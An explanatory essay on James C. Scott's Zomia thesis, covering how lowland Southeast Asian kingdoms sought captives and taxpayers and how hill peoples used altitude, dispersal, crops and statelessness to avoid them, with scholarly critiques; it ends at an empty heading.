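# The Zomia thesis: upland Southeast Asia as a refuge from states

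## What is Zomia, and what did James Scott claim about it?

Zomia is a name for the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and southwestern China, which lie at the edge of every country that shares them. About a hundred million people from ethnic minorities live there. The name is known mostly through James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott (2009) argued that these hill peoples largely descend from people who fled the lowland kingdoms and China, and that they farmed, settled and organised themselves in ways that kept rulers at a distance. If he is right, a weaker population held out beside much stronger neighbours for up to two thousand years, mostly by being hard to reach and hard to tax. Specialists on the region accept parts of this argument and reject others.

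### Hills and valleys

Scott's Zomia covers about 2.5 million square kilometres. It runs from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India, through the uplands of Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Myanmar (Burma), and includes the Chinese provinces of Yunnan, Guizhou and Guangxi and parts of Sichuan. The land rises from 200 or 300 metres above sea level to more than 4,000. An official who had to map Guizhou under the Qing, China's last dynasty, complained that its peaks were "vexingly numerous and ill-disciplined". The Irrawaddy, Salween, Mekong and Red rivers cut through the region, and the monsoon makes many of its tracks impassable for months.

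The region's peoples are also hard to classify. In the *Introduction* to his historical dictionary of them, the anthropologist Jean Michaud (2006) lists 16 million Zhuang, 8 million Yi and around 5 million Hmong, along with many smaller groups such as the Akha, Karen, Kachin and Wa. They speak languages from five families. The lists of highland minorities in six countries add up to 170 groups, but many are counted more than once because they live on both sides of a border. Michaud thinks the number of distinct identities could exceed a thousand.

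Upland settlement partly follows altitude. The Hmong, for instance, have tended to settle between about 1,000 and 1,800 metres, where maize, millet and opium poppies grow well, and have left the slopes and valleys below to others. Their settlements look scattered on a map, but distant upland groups can share a culture. The Akha on the border of Yunnan and the Hani of northern Vietnam recognisably do, though they live more than a thousand kilometres apart. Scott observes that they have more in common with each other than either has with valley people thirty or forty miles (roughly 50 to 65 kilometres) away.

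Most valley farmers grow irrigated rice on permanent fields. Swidden farming is far more common in the hills, where a household clears a plot, burns the vegetation, farms there for a few years, then leaves the plot to regrow and clears another. Most lowlanders follow a large scriptural religion, usually Buddhism. Hill people tend to be animists, who believe that spirits inhabit the natural world, or, since the twentieth century, Christians. When hill people did adopt Buddhism, their version often alarmed lowland elites. The valley harvest also fed kings and monks. Hill farmers produced a surplus too, but according to Scott they paid no taxes to a monarch and no regular tithes to a permanent clergy. He also says that hill families who became rich or powerful seldom stayed so for long or had much influence outside their own locality.

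These contrasts hold on average, but there are large exceptions. Scott found both hierarchical and egalitarian subgroups among the Karen, Kachin, Hmong and Wa. He treated hill kingdoms, such as Nan Chao in Yunnan and Kengtung in what is now Myanmar, as rare and short-lived exceptions that depended on a fertile plateau or a junction of trade routes. Michaud, in *Zomia and beyond* (2010), disagrees. He counts the Shan states of Burma, a string of other Tai-speaking principalities and the "feudal" regimes of the Yi, Dong and Bai, and concludes that the highlands had plenty of states, all of them small and loosely connected, whose rulers subjugated the egalitarian groups around them. The disagreement matters because a farmer who escaped a large state but came under a hill prince's rule was still living in a state, though a smaller one.

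### Where the name came from

The Dutch scholar Willem van Schendel coined the word "Zomia" in his 2002 paper *Geographies of knowing, geographies of ignorance*. He was attacking area studies, the academic habit of dividing the world into regions such as South Asia or Southeast Asia and training separate specialists for each. His purpose had little to do with people fleeing states. He pointed to four settlements in the eastern Himalayas, each about fifty kilometres from the next. Scholars assign Gohaling, in Yunnan, to East Asia; Sakongdan, in Burma, to Southeast Asia; Dong, in India, to South Asia; and Zayü, in Tibet, to Central Asia. Van Schendel thought it preposterous to assume that these places had more meaningful links with four distant centres than with one another.

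He named the neglected region after *zomi*, which means "highlander" in several related languages of Burma, India and Bangladesh. He gave three reasons why it had never become a recognised field of study. During the Cold War, it straddled the communist and capitalist blocs without threatening either enough to attract research money. It contained no important states, and scholars had built their world regions out of groups of states. It also had no lobby of retired colonial experts or of scholars of the written heritage of great civilisations, the two groups that had founded the other fields.

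Van Schendel's region was much bigger than Scott's. It stretched along the Himalayas and across Tibet, and in 2007 van Schendel tentatively extended it to Afghanistan and parts of Central Asia. Michaud was already using a different term, the Southeast Asian Massif, for the southeastern part alone. He finds "Zomia" an awkward name because no highland society outside the Chin Hills on Burma's western border uses the word. He also doubts that Pashtun herders in Pakistan and the kinship-based villagers of southern Laos have enough in common to be studied as one subject. In *Are the Central Himalayas in Zomia?* (2010), the anthropologist Sara Shneiderman judged that the label did not entirely fit that area, but she found Scott's emphasis on highlanders' deliberate choices useful.

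Michaud leaves Tibet out of the Massif because it was a centralised kingdom with a common religion and a long political history, features that Massif societies rarely, if ever, developed. Tibet is higher than nearly all of the Massif and still had a state, so height alone cannot explain why states stayed out of the Massif. Scott agrees, and cites the Andes, where states were in the highlands and stateless peoples lived in the humid lowlands. He argues that states depend on places where farmers can grow a lot of grain close together, which in mainland Southeast Asia mostly happen to be low.

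Scott applied van Schendel's word to roughly Michaud's area, so the borders of "Zomia" depend on who is using the name. The lower elevation limit also varies. It is 500 metres for most of the area in Michaud's dictionary, "three to five hundred" in his later article, and about 300 in Scott's preface. These differences matter little, because the terrain is too broken, and people have moved too often, for any contour line to separate hill people from valley people exactly.

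The population figures differ mainly because the authors counted different territories. Michaud's dictionary gives 80 million for six countries and leaves out India, on the ground that the peoples of its northeast have closer historical ties to the subcontinent. Scott, in *Stilled to silence at 500 metres*, a short version of his argument, borrows that figure. In the book, where Zomia reaches into northeastern India and the Chittagong Hill Tracts of Bangladesh, he writes of 80 to 100 million. Michaud's figure of over 120 million is for van Schendel's larger region, and it rises to over 150 million with the 2007 extension. (Michaud has since brought Northeast India into the Massif as well: Michaud, in *Adjusting Livelihood Structure in the Southeast Asian Massif*, has it stretching over ten countries.)

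These are all modern totals of people whom governments class as minorities, so they are weak evidence of how many people ever lived outside a state. The Zhuang alone would make up a fifth of the 80 million, and Michaud describes them as heavily sinicized, meaning they have adopted much of Chinese culture.

### Rice, distance and the tax collector

Scott's argument begins with what he calls the padi state, a lowland kingdom that depended on the grain and labour of people settled around irrigated rice fields. Irrigated rice yields more per unit of land than almost any other Old World crop, so it can feed a dense population close to a court. But people were scarce. Scott puts Southeast Asia's population density in 1600 at 5.5 people per square kilometre, compared with roughly 35 in India and China. A king's wealth therefore lay mainly in the people he could tax, conscript or put to corvée (unpaid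 labour owed to a ruler), and his armies raided for captives to get more of them.

Rice also suited rulers because of its legibility, the ease with which they could count, locate and tax people and their crops. Rice grows above ground and ripens at about the same time, so a tax collector can estimate the yield before harvest and, if he arrives at harvest, take as much as he likes. Swidden farmers were very hard to tax because their plots were scattered and their villages moved, so Scott described them as "fiscally sterile" to an agrarian treasury.

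States also faced the friction of terrain, meaning the extra time, food and men needed to move goods or troops over long distances, up slopes, and through forest and rain. Even on flat ground, a team of oxen will eat the equivalent of its cartload of grain in less than 250 kilometres. Scott estimates that a court could draw grain and labour from a radius of about 300 kilometres at best, over level ground and good roads. Its trade and prestige reached much further. Hill peoples sold forest products to the lowlands, and ambitious hill chiefs copied royal titles and costume, so people living outside the state were never isolated from it.

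The more a king demanded of his subjects, the more reason they had to leave, and with so much empty land nearby, they could simply walk away.

### The thesis, taken apart

Lowlanders have traditionally seen hill people as "our living ancestors", left behind when others discovered irrigated rice and Buddhism. Scott wrote that hill peoples are instead best understood as "runaway, fugitive, maroon communities" (maroons were escaped slaves who founded their own settlements in the Americas). He argued that over two thousand years they had fled slavery, conscription, taxes, corvée, epidemics and war, and that most had fled the Chinese state. He read much that looks primitive about them as a later adaptation for avoiding capture and for preventing their own chiefs from becoming kings. More tentatively, he extended this argument to their lack of writing. Nearly all hill peoples have legends of having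 lost a script or had it stolen, and Scott suggested that they may have more or less deliberately let it go, because a group can revise a spoken history more easily than a written one.

It helps to split this into five claims, because each could be true while another is false:

1. Lowland states preyed on people, for labour, soldiers, taxes and slaves.
2. Many people fled uphill to get away.
3. Most hill people descend from those who fled.
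4. Hill people chose their farming, social structure and identities in order to keep states away.
5. The strategy worked until about 1945.

Flight may have been common even if most hill people did not descend from fugitives. A small number of refugees could have joined a much larger population that had never lived under a state. Scott's wording on this point varies. His preface describes hill peoples in general as runaways, but his first chapter makes the much weaker claim that the periphery consists "as much of refugees as of peoples who had never been state subjects". He also cites the anthropologist Magnus Fiskesjö, who distinguishes peoples long settled in the hills, such as the Wa, from those who came for refuge, and he concedes that the documentary record before 1500 is somewhat speculative. Historians have questioned the claim about descent most strongly.

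The claim about choice is probably the hardest to test. Swidden may well make crops difficult to tax and still be a sensible way to farm a steep slope where forest is plentiful, and Scott himself mentions the open land and forest as a reason hill farming is so varied. To show that people farmed this way *in order to* avoid a ruler, we would want cases in which the same people changed their farming as the ruler's reach grew or shrank. Selection is a further problem. Scott writes that where China expanded, the people in its path either moved away or stayed and in time became Chinese. The groups that outsiders can still identify as hill peoples would then disproportionately be those that had avoided the state, whether or not they meant to.

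The autonomy of the hills in the last decades before 1945 cannot all be credited to scattering and hiding, because it rested partly on imperial policy. European colonial governments administered many of the hills separately, as a counterweight to lowland majorities who resented foreign rule.

### Borrowed ideas and an expiry date

Scott insisted that none of the book's ideas were originally his, and he named the people he had taken them from. The French anthropologist Pierre Clastres had argued in 1974 that stateless societies in South America had organised themselves to prevent a state, rather than failing to invent one; some were former farmers who gave up their fields and villages after the European conquest brought disease and forced labour. Scott took from Owen Lattimore, a scholar of China's northern frontier, the idea that nomadic herding arose after farming and drew in cultivators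 who had broken away from it. Ernest Gellner, writing on the Berbers of Morocco's High Atlas, had described "marginal" tribes who knew the state and rejected it. Scott drew from him the rule that ethnicity and tribe begin where taxes and sovereignty end.

Edmund Leach's *Political Systems of Highland Burma* (1954) described Kachin communities that swung between an egalitarian order and the hierarchical model of their Shan neighbours. This suggested to Scott that hill people could change their social structure when it suited them. Of the four, only Leach built his theory on fieldwork in the Massif. The general pattern of refuge and refusal came largely from other continents, so whether it fits the Massif depends on local evidence. Critics in France had accused Clastres of romanticising the noble savage, and Michaud remarks that some readers may want to say the same of Scott.

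Scott also wrote that "my analysis largely ceases to be useful" after the Second World War, a limit he elsewhere puts at "say, 1950", because railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters had reduced the friction of terrain. Governments could now reach the hills, wanted the timber and minerals there, and settled lowlanders among the hill peoples. Yet his preface also calls Zomia the largest remaining region whose peoples have not been fully incorporated into nation-states, and his first chapter mentions secessionist movements and armed opposition after independence. These statements are compatible with his limit because, although some hill people did live beyond a government's control after 1945, Scott no longer offers distance and difficult ground as a sufficient explanation.

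## Why did lowland kingdoms fight for people more than for land?

A lowland king usually already had more land than his subjects could plant, so his army often took the inhabitants of a defeated district home instead of occupying the district.

### How few people?

In *Southeast Asia in the Age of Commerce, 1450-1680*, the historian Anthony Reid (1988) gives the same population density for Southeast Asia in 1600 as Scott, 5.5 people per square kilometre, based on a total population of about 23 million. He compares this with about 32 for South Asia and 37 for China without Tibet. Among the kingdoms that bordered the hills, he puts Laos at 2.9, Burma at 4.6 and Siam (now Thailand) at 5.3. Northern and central Vietnam was much more densely populated, at 18.

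Reid reached many of these figures by taking an estimate for 1800 and working backwards, usually at a growth rate of 0.2 per cent a year. The historian David Henley fairly calls them "crude and questionable" in *Population and the Means of Subsistence* (2005). But the contrast with India and China does not depend on the growth rate. Even if the population had not grown between 1600 and 1800, Southeast Asia in 1600 would still have had only about 8 people per square kilometre, a quarter of the South Asian figure.

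Henley agrees that the region was sparsely settled, but disputes that it therefore had plenty of good unfarmed land. He shows that in Indonesia and the Philippines, people were concentrated where the soil was fertile and scarce where it was poor. A 1977 survey found that about half of West Kalimantan, on Borneo, was unsuitable even for swidden rice. His evidence comes from the islands, many of which are wet all year, and he links denser settlement to an annual dry season. The mainland has a dry season, so his objection is probably weaker there, but it is still a reason not to assume that empty land was farmable.

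Average population densities are also misleading because people were unevenly spread. Reid notes that a surprisingly large share of Southeast Asians lived in trading cities or in pockets of intensive rice farming, such as the Red River delta and parts of Upper Burma. He describes the land elsewhere as almost continuous forest. An envoy from Golconda, in southern India, supposedly said that his own master was a king of men, while Siam's was king only of "forests and mosquitoes".

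### Why free land is bad for landlords

The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained why a ruling class in an empty country so often turns to force. (A journal printed the paper the following year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970).)

Suppose a family can clear unowned land and grow 100 baskets of rice a year on it. A landlord who wants the family to work for him has to let it keep about 100 baskets, or it will farm for itself. That leaves him nothing to live on. If the king grants all the land to his nobles, they still compete for workers, and the family can move to whichever estate takes the least. A landlord can take, say, 40 baskets and leave the family 60 only if the king also forbids the family to move.

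Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. Free land and free peasants produce family farms, as in the American North. Once land is scarce enough, free peasants will support landlords by paying rent. If there is both free land and a landlord class, somebody must be stopping the peasants from leaving.

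Domar's main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, but an estate without peasants yielded no income. Its conquests along the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil that drew peasants away from the centre. The government responded by restricting their right to move. As late as the nineteenth century, he points out, a Russian landowner's social standing depended more on how many male peasants he owned than on how much land.

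Domar acknowledged that his argument does not predict which of the pairs a country will end up with, since that depends on politics, which he took as given. He also raised the most awkward case himself, which is that serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death of 1348, even though labour became very scarce. He guessed that landowners could not unite behind serfdom because those who had lost most of their workers wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. Other economic historians have used the case as a direct objection to his argument. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarises their view that the plague weakened serfdom because it left vacant farms for peasants to go to. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) tested Domar's idea on Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped to shape serfdom there, alongside politics and other influences.

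When labour is scarce, a lord has a stronger reason to tie people down, but those people also have a better chance of getting away. The outcome depends on how much force the lord has and how far it reaches.

Domar did not write about Southeast Asia, and his argument fits the region imperfectly. He allowed that a government could support a non-working class out of taxes instead of rents, and Southeast Asian kings took much of their income as grain and corvée owed directly to the crown. But a king could tax only the people he could find. He could also demand a great deal of labour from them, up to six months a year from ordinary subjects in seventeenth-century Siam, according to Reid. Families could perhaps survive this only because plentiful land made the remaining months so productive. Domar inferred the same about Russian serfs who worked for themselves half the time or less.

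### How far could rice travel?

A king also needed his subjects close by, because carrying food uses up food. A simple calculation gives a sense of the limit. It is an illustration, with round numbers, and no court kept such accounts. Let a porter carry 30 kilograms of rice, eat 1 kilogram a day and take the food for his return journey out of the same load. What he delivers is then

30 − 2 × (distance ÷ distance covered per day).

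On flat ground he covers 25 kilometres a day, and in the hills 10.

| Distance from the court | Rice delivered, flat ground | Rice delivered, hills |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 26 kg | 20 kg |
| 100 km | 22 kg | 10 kg |
| 150 km | 18 kg | nothing |
| 300 km | 6 kg | – |
| 375 km | nothing | – |

At Scott's outer limit of about 300 kilometres, the porter still delivers a fifth of his load, but a sensible official would have given up well before that. The hill speed is also plausible. In January 1892, in the dry season, a British lieutenant took a column with pack mules through the eastern Shan states of Burma and averaged barely 13 kilometres a day. At that pace the porter's limit is 195 kilometres.

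Hills reduced a kingdom's size by more than these distances suggest, because area grows with the square of the radius. A court surrounded by hills, with a limit of 150 kilometres instead of 375, could draw on only about a sixth as much land. Scott made a more careful calculation for Mung Yang, a Shan town near the Chinese border, using a formula that estimates walking speed from slope. He found that a small state centred there would have controlled less than a third of the area it could have held on a plain.

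The porter could buy or seize food on the way, as armies did, which would move the limit outward. Traders carried gold, gemstones and rare medicines much further than rice because these goods were worth so much for their weight. The biggest exception is water transport. In thirteenth-century Europe, by an estimate Scott cites, moving goods by sea cost 5 per cent of what it cost by land. If a river boat with a crew of four carried two tonnes of rice 700 kilometres, travelling 25 kilometres a day in each direction, the crew would eat 224 kilograms on the round trip and deliver nearly nine-tenths of the cargo. At half that speed, they would still deliver more than three-quarters.

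*A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (Lieberman 2010), a long review of Scott's book by a leading historian of Burma, points out that the capitals of the last Burmese dynasty, the Kon-baung, took major rice levies from Lower Burma, 700 kilometres away. Scott discusses water transport at length, but Lieberman complains that he never combined it with his 300-kilometre rule. The complaint is justified, because a kingdom on a navigable river was long and thin, so a circle drawn around the palace misrepresents it.

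Scott may also have overstated the effect of the weather. He estimated that the monsoon, which closed the roads from about May to October, shrank a kingdom to between a quarter and an eighth of its dry-season size. He also described war as a dry-season activity, but Lieberman replies that Burmese armies fought some of their key campaigns during the rains.

### Moving the farmer instead of the rice

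Deporting captives to land near the capital overcame both the shortage of labour and the problem of transporting rice. Captives could walk there, and although they had to eat on the road, once settled they grew rice there every year, so nobody had to carry it 300 kilometres.

The numbers of people seized were large for such thinly populated countries. When the Burmese king Hsinbyushin sacked Ayutthaya, the Siamese capital, in 1767, his army brought back as many as 30,000 captives, including officials, artisans, playwrights, dancers and much of the royal family. Siam rebuilt its own population the same way. In the late 1820s, after its army took Vientiane, it removed 6,000 Lao families. By one estimate that Scott quotes, people of Lao, Mon, Khmer, Burmese and Malay origin may by then have been as numerous as the self-identified Siamese in the kingdom's central basin.

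Ordinary soldiers also gained from taking prisoners. The Burmese crown claimed the elephants, horses and weapons, but let whoever seized the other plunder, including people, keep it. In one royal chronicle, an infantryman comes home from an attack on Vientiane with forty captives and sells one of them to the king. Because armies wanted people alive, battles killed relatively few. Reid thinks the wars still held back population growth for centuries, through hunger, deaths on forced marches and the need to be always ready to flee.

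Raiders also went into the hills. The anthropologist Katherine Bowie concluded that most slaves in nineteenth-century northern Thailand had been taken in raids on culturally distinct hill populations. She quotes a British observer, A. C. Colquhoun, who thought the hills around Chiang Mai were so empty because raiders had "systematically hunted" their inhabitants "like wild cattle". As early as the 1290s, a Chinese visitor to the Cambodian capital, whom Reid cites, wrote that its slaves were mountain people and that only the poor owned none. In several lowland languages, the word for "slave" also came to mean "hill person".

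The number of people in bondage is harder to establish. Scott writes that war captives made up three-quarters of the population of Chiang Mai in the late nineteenth century, and that slaves were 17,000 of the 30,000 people in nearby Lamphun. Thailandblog's *Slavery in Thailand, a reappraisal*, which draws mostly on Bowie's article, traces a three-quarters figure to the diary of a Dr Richardson, who travelled to Chiang Mai around 1830. If this is the same figure, it is one visitor's impression and dates from about two generations earlier than Scott says. The raids are not in doubt, and Lieberman, who disputes much else in Scott, refers readers to Bowie's "graphic account" of them.

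Hill people were among the raiders. Scott names the Akha, Palaung and Lisu as frequent victims, and says the Kachin and Karenni at times lived partly by catching and selling their neighbours. In the Chin Hills in the late nineteenth century, a slave was worth four head of cattle, twelve pigs or one good gun. Lieberman adds that hill raiders kept a great many of their captives, so lowland demand cannot explain all of this violence.

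The English word "slave" also covers people in very different circumstances. Reid found that debt was by far the most common cause of bondage, and that slaves, debtors and dependants were not clearly distinct groups. New captives had the lowest status, but their descendants tended to merge into the surrounding population as more captives took their place.

### Holding on to them

Once a court had gathered people, it had to stop them from leaving. Thai officials tattooed slaves and bondsmen on the wrist with a mark identifying their owner, either the king or a particular noble, and bounty hunters searched the forests for runaways. The Burmese army tattooed its recruits. In the early seventeenth century the Burmese king Thalun ordered a register of cultivated land and of his subjects' names, ages, birthdays and children. Royal orders also forbade subjects to move without permission.

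The Burmese kings organised many of their captives into the *ahmudan*, a hereditary royal service population whose members owed the crown a particular kind of work, such as building boats, weaving cloth, or serving as cavalry, gunners or infantry. Scott estimates that captives and their descendants made up 15 to 25 per cent of the kingdom's roughly two million people in the late eighteenth century. Around the capital, royal service people were at least a quarter of the population. Scott also cited Lieberman's research for the claim that more than half of the *ahmudan* were slaves or descended from slaves, but Lieberman says his figure was under 40 per cent.

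Even official titles could reflect that people mattered more than land. A Siamese official might be called "Lord of a Thousand Men", whereas a European duke's title would have named a place. Scott took this as typical of the region, but Lieberman objects that Burmese and Vietnamese titles did not follow the pattern.

A more serious problem is Scott's evidence that people kept escaping. He reasons that subjects must have been fleeing because kings repeatedly banned flight. This is plausible, but a ban shows that a court was worried, not how many people left. Lieberman found no Burmese-language material in Scott's notes, and only four citations from a published collection of more than 10,000 royal orders. Better sources were available, such as local inquests, contracts and inventories of resources.

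### Why squeezing harder failed

Scott claims that these kingdoms tended to destroy themselves. The subjects nearest the palace were the easiest to tax, so they bore the heaviest burden and were the most likely to leave. Suppose a court needs 100,000 baskets of rice and has 1,000 households within reach. Each owes 100 baskets. If 200 households leave and the court's needs stay the same, the remaining 800 owe 125 each, and some who could barely manage 100 will leave too.

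When the outlying allies of Pegu, in Lower Burma, deserted its king in the late sixteenth century, he demanded more from the kingdom's core, forcing monks into the army and executing deserters. Farmers disappeared in large numbers, and by the end of the century his enemies had sacked the city of Pegu. Around 1800 the Kon-baung king Bò-daw-hpaya set off another exodus. His attack on Siam had failed, there had been a famine, and he was conscripting labour to build hundreds of pagodas, including one meant to be the largest in the world.

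A prudent king would have kept his demands just below the point at which people fled. Scott gives several reasons why kings so often demanded more. Harvests varied, while the court wanted a steady income. Nobody could restrain a reckless monarch. Kings also did not know what their subjects could bear, because officials lied to them. After a fire in Rangoon in 1810, the officials who counted the houses for a new register left out 1,000 of 2,500. One historian estimates that the crown lost between 10 and 40 per cent of its revenue to this kind of concealment.

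A kingdom that lost people every year had to replace them, and war was the quickest way to do it, so peace could be dangerous too. Scott attributes the decline of an earlier Burmese dynasty after 1626 partly to a long period without enough new captives. The contest was futile for the region as a whole, because each king took his captives from another king's taxpayers.

Many of the people a king lost had not gone far. Private bondsmen owed the crown no corvée labour, so a farmer could escape it by selling himself to a nobleman. Reid notes that successive kings denounced the practice. Others moved to a rival kingdom or joined an unregistered floating population. Some went to the hills, but a taxpayer's disappearance from the royal records is not evidence that he went there.

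### Were the states really so weak?

Scott took much of this account from Lieberman's earlier work on Burma. Lieberman still accepts that the Kon-baung kings had trouble with subjects who fled and with a disorganised service population, but he denies that the account describes Southeast Asian states in general. Scott wrote that the gaps between strong kingdoms lasted longer than the kingdoms did. In his history of the mainland from about 800 to 1830, Lieberman found instead that periods of collapse in Burma, Siam and Vietnam were far shorter than periods of rule, and that they became shorter and less disruptive as institutions improved.

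If he is right, and he has worked with the Burmese documents, which Scott had not, the spiral of taxation and flight explains particular crises but not the long-term trend. The survival of independent hill peoples would also be harder to explain. They could not wait for the kingdom below to fall apart, because each century brought one that was likely to last longer.

*Zomia reconsidered* (2010) summarises the review by Lieberman, who thinks maritime commerce mattered as much to military success as manpower did. Scott had conceded that trade was often more profitable than taxing peasants, and that even inland Upper Burma relied heavily on tolls. But he argued that manpower still came first, because a king needed men to defend a trade route. He could point to a Dutch estimate of 1714 that the trading state of Johor, on the Malay Peninsula, could send 6,500 men into battle, when a Vietnamese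 army numbered 22,740.

But a ruler with money could also hire soldiers. Reid describes kings who employed European and Japanese mercenaries full time, and these men killed far more efficiently than conscripted farmers. Populous rice kingdoms did not always replace trading ones, as Scott suggested they did. Lieberman lists a succession of thinly populated maritime powers around the Straits of Malacca, from Srivijaya to Melaka and then to Aceh, Banten and Johor. It seems safer to treat manpower and trade as two sources of strength, with manpower counting for more in the inland kingdoms, which were closest to the hills.

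Lieberman challenges the premise that land was plentiful. Peasants in parts of Upper Burma were short of it under the Kon-baung, and he thinks this pressure helped cause the disorder that Scott blamed on royal demands for labour. By Domar's reasoning, a landlord in such a district could have lived on rent from free tenants, with no need to pursue workers. A country with 4.6 people per square kilometre could still have crowded fields around its capital, especially after kings had forcibly resettled captives there for generations.

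Even with Lieberman's corrections, the hills remain beyond the tax collector's reach. Rice could travel 700 kilometres to the Burmese capitals because it could be shipped on the Irrawaddy. The Shan Hills, just east of Mandalay, were closer to the court than some downriver towns but lay outside the kingdom's effective limits. Raiding the hills was easier than taxing them, because raiders had no grain to haul home and their captives walked. Hill villagers could therefore live beyond a king's power to tax them but well within range of his slave raiders.

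## How did altitude, dispersal and movement keep states away?

Hill people faced both tax collectors and slave raiders, and what worked against one did not always work against the other. A tax collector has to find the same village every year, at a time when it has something to give, while a slave raider has to find it only once.

### High ground and heavy rain

A determined army could reach most hill villages, but it could rarely stay. The troops burned the houses and any crops above ground, and then needed food brought in. According to Scott, a hostile population could wait for the rains to break the supply line, after which a garrison without hill allies starved or retreated. When British troops tried to clear rebels from Minbu, in Upper Burma, in 1886, the rains drove them back. By the end of August they held only a narrow strip along the river.

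Cold and fog could also stop an army. In a Burmese chronicle, a force pursuing the ruler of Mogaung, in the far north, turned back because snow blocked the passes and the fog did not lift until noon. Defenders added obstacles by felling trees across the paths and setting traps in narrow places, where a few people could hold off many.

The same slopes made life harder for the people living on them. A nineteenth-century traveller crossed Guizhou without seeing a cart, because people and animals carried everything on their backs. Hill rice generally fails above 1,000 metres, so families who lived higher had to rely on other food. But the mosquitoes that carry malaria were rare above 900 metres, which gave people a good reason to live there whether or not a state was nearby.

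### Scattering, up to a point

The best-documented example of dispersal dates from around 2000, when the Burmese army was forcing Karen villagers to live beside its bases, where it could tax them and make them work as porters. Those who escaped went upstream into the hills. Their old villages had had 15 to 25 households, but their "hiding villages" seldom had more than seven, and these split into single families when soldiers came close. They planted several tiny plots instead of one large one and hid their rice in small lots, so a patrol that found one family would find little food.

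This meant giving up most schooling, trade and religious observance, and some people lived for days on roots and leaves. Scott thinks people can live this way only for a short time. Birds and wild animals do more damage to an isolated field than to a group of fields that ripen together, and a family on its own has nobody to feed it through an illness.

A family on its own is also easy to kidnap. To resist slave raiders, a village needed enough people in one place to fight. In the late eighteenth century, many Karen who lived on the invasion routes between Burma and Siam moved into remote mountains along the Salween. There they lived together rather than dispersing, in longhouses they built on ridges they could defend.

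Moving away was easier for swidden farmers than for lowlanders, because they would have left their plots within a few years anyway, while an irrigated field might contain generations of work. When Thai officials pressed Mien and Hmong villagers for corvée in 1921, the villagers fled into the forest and disappeared from the official record. French officials in Laos complained that whole villages moved to avoid maintaining a nearby road. But people could keep moving only while there was somewhere else to farm, and refugees often drove out the people already living there.

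### Food that soldiers have to dig up

If soldiers reach a village soon after the harvest, when the rice is in barns, they can carry off what they want and burn the rest in a day. The villagers must then leave or starve.

The second village grows cassava, a starchy root from South America. The roots grow on plots scattered through the forest and can stay in the ground for up to two years after they ripen. The soldiers have to find each plot and dig up the roots one by one. If they burn the field, they destroy only the leaves. The roots are also hard to transport as food, because fresh cassava has less than half the food energy of rice by weight. A porter who could carry rice 150 kilometres through the hills before eating his whole load would finish a load of cassava after about 65 kilometres. Once the soldiers have gone, the villagers can come back and dig up the remaining roots.

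Crop variety also helped keep states away. A swidden farmer might grow sixty or more kinds of plant, which ripened at different times, so no one could seize the whole year's food at once.

This argument has limits. Cassava, maize and the sweet potato reached Southeast Asia only after Europeans had sailed to the Americas, so they cannot explain how anyone avoided a state in the year 1000. Before those crops arrived, people had taro and yams as root crops. Of the sixteen crops Scott compares for their usefulness in escaping states, only five can be left in the ground, one of them only briefly. Maize, which he rates very highly, stands in the open as rice does, and its advantage is that it grows on land too high, steep or dry for hill rice. The comparison leaves out hill rice, a staple in much of the region. Stored hill rice can be burned as easily as any other stored grain.

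### Nobody to bribe, and then a prophet

Rulers liked to govern distant people through a chief who could collect tribute and be taken hostage if it did not arrive. Many hill societies had no suitable chief. The anthropologist Anthony Walker found that a Red Lahu headman led only a "collection of jealously independent households". Because land was plentiful and nobody owned it permanently, a household that quarrelled with its headman could clear a plot elsewhere. An official who captured or bribed the headman gained no hold over the other households.

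A British chief commissioner wrote that his forces had to subdue the Kachin and Palaung areas "hill by hill". He found it impossible to negotiate with the Chin as a people, since no one had authority over more than a few villages. When the British set up a chief in an egalitarian Chin area and helped him give lavish feasts to win status, a new cult spread that rejected community feasts. The Lisu of northern Thailand satisfied officials by naming a headman who had no influence.

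Still, the British conquered those hills. Ruling a people without leaders was slow and expensive, but such a people also had nobody to organise a common defence or bargain with slave raiders.

Prophets sometimes filled this gap. A clan elder who called for war might seem to be working for his own relatives, but a monk or healer stood outside those rivalries. Many hill peoples also hoped for a just king who would come and end their taxes, an idea they had largely adapted from lowland religion. Walker described how a Lahu prophet typically rose. A village priest had a mystical experience, often while ill, and began to heal people. Patients came from other villages, and some decided he was divine. He told them to change their diet and rituals. When he finally proclaimed a new order, the lowland state sent troops.

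Between 1796 and 1807 a Buddhist monk of Han Chinese origin rallied the Lahu, who rose alongside the Wa and Bulang against their Tai overlords' demands for taxes and corvée labour. Imperial troops crushed the revolt, and many Lahu fled south into Burma. In 1937 a rumour spread in Vietnam's Central Highlands that a python-god had returned. It united peoples whom French ethnographers had catalogued as separate tribes, and many of them stopped farming for a time.

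Hill people who joined these movements gave up much of what had protected them. Followers might gather in one place and leave their fields unplanted, and troops now had a leader to kill. Scott suggests that people took this risk when they could no longer escape in their usual ways.

### Salt, rhinoceros horn and captives

The hills were always connected to the lowlands by trade. In 1784 Siam sent a trade mission to Beijing with ivory, rhinoceros horn, peacock feathers, rubies and scented woods, nearly all of which the Karen had supplied. Hill people bought salt, dried fish, cloth and iron tools from the valleys. Steel axes made clearing forest far easier, so this trade gave hill people one of the tools they needed to live away from the valleys.

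Hill sellers often had the better bargaining position. Someone with a bag of gems could take it to a market in another kingdom, but a small valley state could not move and might depend on the trade for its own exports. Scott thinks some courts even avoided assimilating their hill neighbours because they feared these people would become rice farmers and stop gathering forest goods. If so, being useful to the courts, as well as being hard to reach, helped these peoples keep their autonomy.

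Some hill groups also dominated the valley below them. In the Bhamo district, on the upper Irrawaddy, almost every village paid a Kachin group for protection, and Kachin chose the headmen. A protector wanted his villages to prosper, but a rival group several days' walk away had no such interest. It could raid one of those villages and leave, and the protector would then raid a village that paid the rival. Such raids emptied whole districts. In the Kubo valley of Upper Burma, Chin raiders carried off so many Shan that a town of 500 households shrank to 28. Lowland documents described hill allies as tributaries, though the payments often went from the valleys to the hills.

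### Escape, or just sensible farming?

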